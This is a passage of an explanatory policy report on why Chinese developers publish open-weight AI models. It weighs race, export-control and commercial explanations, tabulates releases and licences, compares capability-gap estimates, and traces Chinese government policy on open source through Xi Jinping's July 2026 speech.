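# What China's open-weight AI releases show about its development priorities

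## What is in dispute, and what would count as evidence?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models this way since 2023, and more visibly since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The leading US companies keep the weights of their best models private. China's government has praised and encouraged the open releases.

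Observers disagree about what the open releases show. Some think China puts winning an AI race first. Others see the releases as an adaptation to US limits on the chips China can buy, or as the ordinary conduct of firms that trail a market leader. This matters because some people in the industry now want governments to slow it down. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to help "pace" development. Such a slowdown would mean little if China were unwilling to join it, and people on both sides of that argument cite the open releases as a clue.

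### What it means to publish the weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a collection of billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts until the system predicts text well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that these numbers hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them.

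The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished weights avoids the expense of training and needs only suitable chips and software to run the model, though running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It occupies chips for as long as people use the model, and more users require more chips, so a company with few chips may struggle to serve its users while also training its next model. Much of the argument over Chinese motives is about that difficulty.

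Companies can give outsiders different degrees of access to an AI model. A company may keep a model to itself, offer it only through an app, or sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's own computers. It may also let those customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In all these cases the company holds the weights, so it can monitor use, refuse a customer, fix a fault for everybody at once or withdraw the model. With an open-weight release, the user holds a copy and can run it offline, retrain it and, under most licences, pass it on, all without paying the developer.

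Full open source requires more than this. The Open Source Initiative's widely cited definition calls for the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Few well-known models meet that standard. Chinese companies and officials usually say "open source" when they mean open weights, and Western reporting often does the same. Hajdari compares an open model to a published recipe and a closed one to a dish that diners can get only at the restaurant. The comparison suits full open source better, because an open-weight release provides a finished model that anyone can copy and adapt, but not the recipe for making it.

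Nobody can recall a published model, because it is a set of files that people can copy. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take the files down, which will stop many casual users but won't affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't make users install a later fix, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them. A government that wants to control publication therefore has to act before the release.

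### The companies and the chip controls

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a survey of the field from Stanford University. Six companies come up again and again in the dispute:

- DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which still finances it.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen family of models.
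- Moonshot AI, a start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, makes Kimi.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company that former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime founded in 2021, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training large models and the equipment for making them. It added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules.

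### Three readings of the releases

The race-first reading holds that open releases show China prioritizes reaching the most powerful AI quickly over safety or restraint. The goal of this supposed race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, or the superintelligence that might follow it. When laboratories publish their models, each can build on the others' best work instead of paying to repeat it, so the whole national field moves faster. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes this mechanism in detail. Proponents of this reading also argue that a government very worried about dangerous AI would be unlikely to let its companies release strong models to the entire world.

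Some claims about a Chinese grand strategy fall outside this dispute. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee call open-weight distribution a deliberate, state-backed strategy to expand global dependence on China. That claim is about markets and influence, and it could be true even if China's leaders had no interest in superintelligence.

On the export-control reading, Chinese companies publish their models' weights because they are short of chips. A company may have enough hardware to train a good model but lack the much larger, permanent supply needed to run it for millions of users. If it publishes the weights, others can run the model in their own data centres. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it posted the weights later the same month. Cheung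 and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, make a stronger version of the argument that extends to the state. They say Beijing backs open weights because it lags in computing power and because published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to real models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, more cautiously, told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

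On the commercial reading, a company that trails the leader gives its product away to win users, recruits and investors, then earns money from services around it. This explanation doesn't depend on a race or a blockade. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, made a similar argument in March 2024, before the company began publishing its Kimi models. In an interview quoted by Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, he said that open-sourcing a leading model would very likely be irrational, and that laggards were the ones who might do it. Trust also matters. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that American customers will not accept a Chinese company's API, so a Chinese company that wants them has to let them run the model themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether any of this will pay in the long run.

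These readings can all be true of a single company, and DeepSeek comes close to being an example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is one of the few Chinese executives who talk about AGI as a goal. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang also told investors in May 2026 that China has only five percent of America's computing power. In a 2024 interview, Liang gave a third kind of reason, saying that contributing to open source "earns us respect". A laboratory can want to build the most powerful AI in the world and also publish its models' weights because it lacks the computing power to serve the models itself. Kotasthane and colleagues, who count five explanations where this report groups them into three, call the practice overdetermined, meaning that more reasons support it than it needs. For a similar reason, Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity.

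So it is more useful to ask which reason the open releases would stop without than to ask which reading is true.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about the releases often slide between four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One dispute is over what the companies want. Relevant evidence includes founders' statements, research agendas and spending. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that AGI is less of a theme among Chinese developers than among American ones, though Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions. It also finds more effort in China going into efficiency, adoption and physical machines such as robots.

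Another dispute is over what China's leadership wants, and companies' ambitions are weak evidence of that. DeepSeek seems to have reached its breakthrough with little or no direct state support, and political attention came afterwards. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race to AGI misleading and says that China's strategy puts long-term development goals first. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a bottom-up movement towards AGI that is gradually gaining influence among top policymakers, and treats a decision by Beijing to "race" rather than "explore" as still to come. The two accounts differ in emphasis, but both allow that companies may be racing to AGI even though the government has not chosen to.

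Another question is why companies publish the weights. The decision is primarily each company's own. When Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series behind an API in 2026, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought business reasons were the most likely explanation, since Alibaba has the infrastructure to serve users and other cloud services to sell them. The state mostly permits and encourages releases, and its reasons for permitting one may differ from the company's reasons for making it.

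The last claim is about whether the leadership would accept a capability cap, a binding limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build, such as a ceiling on the amount of computation used in training. A capability cap differs from a release restriction, which limits the publication or transfer of a model but not its development. A government could forbid its companies to publish strong models while continuing to build them in secret as fast as it could. It could also sign a treaty that limits training computation and let companies publish everything below the limit. Even a government that was racing might sign if it thought it was losing or feared where the race would end, provided its rival was bound as well.

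Hajdari's article shows how naturally the claims merge. It begins with the observation that Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to slow down, and supports this with the shrinking gap between US and Chinese models and with China's preference for openness. The gap is a fact about what companies have achieved, and the openness is a fact about how they distribute it. Neither says what the leadership would do if somebody offered it a mutual limit. (The article also records that China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which points the other way, though not very hard, since the declaration binds nobody.)

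### How much an open release can prove

An observation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If it is equally likely under both, it is almost no help in deciding which is right, even if it is striking.

A worked example makes this concrete. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose someone compares two views, that the race is the main reason for the releases and that the chip controls are, and begins by giving each a probability of 50%. Suppose also that Chinese companies would publish their weights with a probability of 80% if the race-first view were right and 90% if the export-control view were right. Then the companies publish. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the race-first view is now

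(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.47.

The person's confidence in the race-first view has fallen from 50% to about 47%. Swapping the two figures would raise it to about 53%, so it changes little either way. To move from 50% to 80%, they would need an observation four times as likely under the race-first view as under its rival, and open release is much weaker evidence than that.

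The 80% figure is disputable, and if anything it may be too high, because a racing company has good reason to withhold weights that rivals could copy. The American companies that pursue AGI most explicitly keep their best models closed. By late 2025, even Meta, which did more than any other US company to popularise open weights, was reportedly planning a closed successor to its Llama models. Luong writes that this was partly out of concern that Chinese laboratories had used Llama to catch up. Publishing makes more sense for a company that is behind in the race, but the commercial reading also depends on the company being behind.

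The number of releases does not change the result much, because the same few companies made them under the same chip shortage and the same government policy. The tenth release therefore adds very little evidence to the first. Applying the rule once per model would treat each release as independent evidence, and ten releases at these odds would push the probability of the race-first view down to about 24%. Counting each Chinese release as further proof of a race is an equally bad mistake in the other direction.

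### Observations on which the readings differ

Situations where the readings lead to different expectations are more useful. The table lists what we would expect to see if each reading were right about the main reason for publishing.

| Situation | Race-first | Export-control | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some companies keep their best models closed | Those nearest the frontier | Those with enough chips to serve their own users | Those with customers they can charge |
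| A Chinese model takes a clear lead | Its developer stops publishing, to keep rivals from copying it | Publishing goes on while chips for inference are scarce | Its developer stops publishing and sells access |
| Chips become plentiful | Bigger training runs, little change in openness | More closed models | Little change, unless paying customers arrive too |

ByteDance and Alibaba have both held back top models, and both have plenty of hardware and many customers, so their behaviour fits the export-control and commercial readings about equally well. Kotasthane and colleagues instead see Alibaba as evidence against the export-control reading, because it has the most chips of any company in China and also publishes the most models, which should not happen if scarcity drives publication. The disagreement depends partly on whether one counts all of Alibaba's models or only the strongest. A start-up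 with heavy demand and few chips is a cleaner test. Moonshot was in that position in July 2026 and published, as the export-control reading implies, but it has also sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its models, which is a commercial motive.

No Chinese company has yet held a clear lead in AI, so whether one would keep releasing open models is untested. In August 2026 Webster reported a rough consensus in Silicon Valley that the best open Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones. If a Chinese company pulled ahead and then closed its models, that would count against the export-control reading. It would not help decide between the racing and commercial readings, since both give a leader reason to stop sharing.

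Changes in chip supply have already produced some evidence. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied forks, the copies programmers make of a public software project to build on it. Around major US policy events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls, which suggests that the controls made open models more valuable to Chinese programmers. This finding is about the use of open models, so it is only indirect evidence of why companies publish them.

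China's response when chip supply loosens is also evidence of its priorities. After Washington relaxed its controls on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to favour its domestic chip industry. A leadership that valued speed above everything would presumably have taken the chips, but one preparing for a long contest might well have refused them. The episode therefore weighs more against the claim that China is sprinting than against the claim that it is racing at all.

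The most direct evidence of the leadership's priorities is how the state handles dangerous capabilities. Webster argues that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider the release of models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may have thought the risk was small, or that the benefits justified a serious one. We can tell these explanations apart only when a company develops a model that can plainly do great harm, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen. The race-first reading would be much stronger if officials let companies publish even that model, and somewhat weaker if they required tests or safeguards first.

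A ban on publishing weights would show concern about security, but a government determined to win the AI race would also keep its strongest weights at home. The draft export rules of October 2026 are ambiguous for the same reason. Only a limit on what Chinese developers may build, or a serious offer to negotiate one, would be direct evidence about a capability cap.

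## What have Chinese developers released, and what have they held back?

Chinese developers were publishing weights well before DeepSeek's R1 made the practice famous. The team behind Z.ai released GLM-130B in August 2022 and its first chat model, ChatGLM, in March 2023, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Alibaba followed in August 2023 with Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Both companies were soon offering a small open model alongside a larger closed one. Alibaba sold access to its bigger Qwen models through its cloud service. Z.ai launched GLM-4 in January 2024 and that June released the weights of a version with only 9 billion parameters.

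DeepSeek published its best work, releasing V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It made R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering, and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. In July 2025 Z.ai published GLM-4.5 and Moonshot published Kimi K2, sixteen months after Moonshot's founder had said that only laggards would open-source a leading model. In November 2025 Moonshot released a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, which anyone could also download. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it to be the most capable Chinese model of any kind at the time of its release.

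Nearly all the large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 512 experts per layer and uses 11 at a time, so about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active. The total parameter count determines how much memory a host needs, and the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each word requires.

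The table lists the main releases. "Best model" means the strongest general model the company was offering customers, because outsiders can't see what it keeps in-house.

| Model | Weights published | Total / active parameters | Licence | Developer's best model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Aug 2023 | 7B / all | Alibaba's own | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | DeepSeek's own | Yes |
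| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | 671B / 37B | MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T / 32B | Modified MIT | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355B / 32B | MIT | Yes |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B / 40B | MIT | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Apr 2026 | 35B / 3B | Apache 2.0 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | MIT | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | – | MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 27 Jul 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Kimi K3 License | Yes, after 11 days |
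| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Aug 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | Custom | Yes, without some features |
| GLM-5.3 | Late Aug 2026 | – | – | Yes, after two weeks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 Nov 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | – | Yes, after 12 days |

The largest open Chinese model roughly quadrupled in size in the nineteen months between DeepSeek's V3 and Kimi K3. Country News reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, were tied for largest before K3, at 1.6 trillion parameters each. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, which makes it far too large to run on a personal computer.

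Some of the later gains came without a new base model. Developers first train a base model on an enormous body of text, then improve it by post-training, much of which is trial and error on tasks that a program can grade. In a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its improvement came from post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. This matters to anyone who wants to control publication, because other people can also post-train a published base model.

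*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring open-weight model in the world on 3 December 2026. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier.

### What stayed closed

Alibaba is the most complicated case, because it publishes many models but until recently withheld its best ones, the tier it calls Max. In February 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, and several smaller versions followed. CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* (2026) reported that the first open model in the next series had 35 billion parameters. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen3.6 model available only through its API. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

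The Qwen team's model card describes Qwen3.8 as the first Max-class model the team has opened, so holding back the best Qwen3.6 continued an old practice, and the change came in August. The newly opened model was also well ahead of its closed predecessor on DeepSWE 1.1, a software-engineering test. By Alibaba's own figures, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6, compared with 21.6 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max and 70 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

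However, Alibaba reserves some of Qwen3.8's features for customers who pay to use it through the company's API. The downloadable version handles only text and always reasons step by step before answering. The API version also accepts images, can answer without reasoning first, handles about a million tokens (short chunks of text) at once by default and has built-in tools.

ByteDance has changed much less. Its main Doubao models are still closed, though it publishes some side projects, such as Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter text model released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. Classifying companies by whether they have released any open weights would wrongly group ByteDance with DeepSeek, so it is more useful to ask whether they have released their best model.

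Several companies have also begun to release weights days or weeks after launching a model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own app and API from 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. It did the same with K3.1 Pro, which customers could use from 23 October and download from 4 November. Moonshot was the only seller of each model until it released the weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, because the model had become good at breaking into software. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds.

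A developer can also release a model's weights but try to leave out a particular ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights.

### What the licences ask

The MIT licence on R1 imposes almost no conditions. The largest models released since then have tended to come with more, and most of the new conditions apply to companies that want to sell access to the model.

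Moonshot's licences show the change most clearly. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a paragraph to the MIT licence. It charged no fee, but it required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently on screen.

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, keeps the display rule and adds a much stricter one. It defines "Model as a Service" as letting outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs. If a business that offers this service and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, the business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Because the threshold counts the whole group's revenue, a cloud company above it would need an agreement even if it earned only a few thousand dollars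 from K3. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

This rule doesn't apply to most other users, including companies that run K3 for their own staff or build it into a specific feature of an app, and customers of Moonshot's certified partners. A hospital with enough hardware could download K3 and use it internally without asking anyone, but Amazon could not add it to its cloud catalogue without permission.

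Willison (2026) noticed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer called K3's licence a modified MIT licence and consistently described the model as open-weight rather than open source. On the day the weights came out, seven companies were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This is consistent with the hosts having signed agreements with Moonshot, but the expense of running such a large model could also explain the shared price.

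Alibaba now divides its models in a similar way. It released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and resale. The Max-class weights came with a custom licence and, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, new limits. Alibaba has set conditions for large users before. Its 2023 licence for Qwen-7B required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission. MiniMax has gone further than either company. It released M2 under the MIT licence in October 2025, but its 2026 licence for M2.7 requires written permission for commercial use.

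The weights remain public under all of these terms, and a licence does little to stop someone who intends to break the law. But because of the terms, the label "open" is a poor guide to who may earn money from a model.

### How far behind the best US models?

Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. They differ mostly because the evaluators tested different things and converted scores into months in different ways.

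CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the easiest to follow, because it explains its method. The centre treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI (2026) estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

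CAISI estimated V4's lag in months by finding the American model that it matched in ability. This was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested that V4 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers had less chance to tune their models to them. V4 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions, and scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a well-known public test of software repairs. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into another language, V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

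The company's number and the government's may both be right, because they probably measure different things. Developers work on the public tests they know buyers look at, so a model can be two months behind on familiar problems and eight months behind on unfamiliar ones.

CAISI (2026) later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Other evaluators have concentrated on hacking, where the stakes are highest. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. For GLM-5.3, Barry estimated the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* using an index from the research group Epoch AI, while CAISI put it at about four months, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*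 (2026).

The shortest estimates come from Raschka, who used a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out.

| Model | Evaluator | What the tests covered | Distance from the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
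| DeepSeek R1 | Raschka | General ability | 130 days at release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | General ability | 95 days at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

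How a model compares with the leading American models can also vary widely by subject. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, when it appeared, beat those models at building the visible parts of websites. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below them at hacking.

### Why months and points differ

A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, while a gap in points measures how much better the leaders are today. The two may not change together, because the leaders advance in jumps, whenever one of them releases a new model.

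In Raschka's figures for 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a gap of 31 points and 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo had 323, a gap of 45 points and 177 days. Ergo's gap was about one and a half times Kimi's in points but nearly twice Kimi's in days.

The number of days behind also grows even if the model doesn't change. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Moonshot caused some of the original 64-day lag, because it had let customers use the model for 12 days before publishing the weights. The lag in open weights therefore differs somewhat from China's lag in AI. It includes the time a company waits before publishing, and it excludes closed Chinese models such as Doubao and anything American laboratories have built but not yet released.

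Measuring the gap in points has a different weakness, because the result depends on which tests are used. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its main index, and K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46 while Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model, stayed at 58. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. More of the new index uses private questions, which may have removed an advantage that K3.1 Pro had on familiar material. But the firm also changed the subjects, adding a test of scientific research on which K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the leading model 63%, so the private questions can't explain all of the increase. K3.1 Pro still ranked first among all the models on one test of work in a computer terminal.

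Keeping the same tests for years doesn't solve the problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is suited to the models of its time. Once the best models get nearly everything right, an old test no longer shows how far ahead they are, so the models behind them seem to have caught up.

### Has the gap narrowed since January 2025?

The lag has probably shrunk by about a third to a half. The best evidence comes from comparisons that use one method throughout. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, counting from OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and K3.1 Pro was 64. By December, a month after its release, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, which is still less than R1's lag at release. UK AISI found a similar change in hacking, from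 a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

However, the choice of starting date makes the trend look stronger. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from July 2024, was only 71 days behind the frontier at release, about as close as K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers have closed much of their own gap since R1, but open models as a group were already about this close two years earlier.

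The current figure also depends heavily on one company. In late October 2026, the best downloadable models scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader. The gap fell to 12 points on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

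## How has the Chinese government encouraged open source?

The Chinese government promoted open source in AI before large language models existed. In a three-year plan published in 2016 (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), it promised support for open-source software and hardware platforms. The State Council, China's cabinet, then made openness a principle of national policy in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which set goals for AI up to 2030.

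The last of the plan's four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open" (开源开放). Under this heading, the cabinet asked companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results, and asked military and civilian researchers to share resources. The principle was largely about pooling effort inside China, though the cabinet also wanted the country to take part in AI research abroad. Another principle was to let the market lead, with companies choosing their own technical route. The government has kept both principles, which conflict when a company would rather not publish.

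China's five-year plans guide public investment and the work of local governments. The 14th plan, which took effect in 2021, brought open source into the national digital strategy. According to Jin and colleagues, the government used the plan to encourage open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs, datasets and application services.

In July 2025 the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech (Geopolitechs, 2025). Jin and colleagues summarise the plan's passages on openness as support for open-source collaboration across borders, shared AI resources and lower barriers to using the technology. The plan was a diplomatic proposal rather than an instruction to Chinese ministries.

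A month later, the State Council issued the instructions in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of "opinions" addressed to every province and ministry. Item 11, headed "Promote a thriving open-source ecosystem", explicitly mentions AI models, which the State Council wanted developers to gather and open up along with tools and datasets. The council also called for a system to evaluate and reward open-source contributions, and encouraged universities to count them towards students' course credits and the recognition of staff. It wanted China to develop open-source projects with international influence.

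The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, briefly promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem and its supporting mechanisms. The government's annual work report, published alongside it, was more enthusiastic. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), quotes the report's claim that Chinese models "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem" and its promise to support open-source AI communities. Chorzempa adds that the plan does not stop companies such as Alibaba from becoming more closed. The earlier texts don't either, since none of them requires a company to publish its weights.

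### Money, procurement, standards and institutions

Very little of the money in these documents is tied to openness. In item 13 of the "AI+" opinions, the State Council promised to support AI in general with more public funding, more "patient capital" (investment that can wait years for a return) and government procurement. Item 11, on open source, has no budget or numerical target. In item 10, the State Council also encouraged "Model as a Service", which companies can use to earn money from either open or closed models. Nothing in the text excludes companies that publish no weights from the funding.

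The Chinese government supports open source partly through the OpenAtom Foundation, a non-profit founded in June 2020 with the backing of the industry ministry. The newsletter China Policy describes the foundation as the link between open-source developers and the state. Its founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. It hosts open-source projects and has seats on the committees that write national standards for them. Xie Shaofeng, who spent two decades at the ministry, has chaired it since March 2026.

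The foundation also makes open-source projects easier for the state to buy. A government office may hesitate to depend on software that a single company controls, because the company could change the terms or neglect the product. If the company moves the project into the foundation, the project becomes shared infrastructure, which the standards bodies can classify and state-owned enterprises can buy. The system's clearest success so far is openEuler, an operating system backed by Huawei and OpenAtom, which accounted for 57.3% of new server operating systems installed in China in 2025.

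Officials have been extending this support from software to AI models. A voluntary national standard on open-source licences took effect in March 2025, making it easier for buyers to tell what a licence requires of them. A draft standard for platforms that host open-source models is under review. Alibaba Cloud and OpenAtom helped draft it.

The government also regulates the open-source AI it promotes. Under rules from August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public an AI service that could sway opinion. The regulator had accepted 748 filings by the end of 2025. It can also penalise the hosts of open-source communities if they fail to verify users' identities or promptly remove problematic models. China Policy warns that the paperwork is hardest for the small developers that open source is supposed to help.

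China also bars foreign models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which leaves the home market to Chinese ones. This may benefit Chinese developers more than anything in item 11, but it helps ByteDance's closed Doubao as much as DeepSeek's open-weight models.

### What Xi Jinping said in July 2026

The strongest official statement on openness came on 17 July 2026, when Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) offers four observations on how countries should handle AI.

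In his first point, Xi called AI a new engine of growth and said countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that all industries could benefit. He did not mention model weights or any company.

The second observation was about security. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. Without naming the United States, he also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. The third observation was about the diversity of civilisations, and the fourth was about global governance, including the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

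Xi then described China's own approach, comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In the Chinese text, he closed by warning that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control.

Much of the second observation was already policy. The State Council called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response in almost the same words in Item 14 of its "AI+" opinions (Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, 2025). The reference to loss of control was newer. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. But Arcesati doubts it shows that the leadership shares the international safety community's worry about systems whose goals diverge from people's. "Control"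 in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a modest but real change, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches or mention it only in passing.

### Did Xi endorse open weights?

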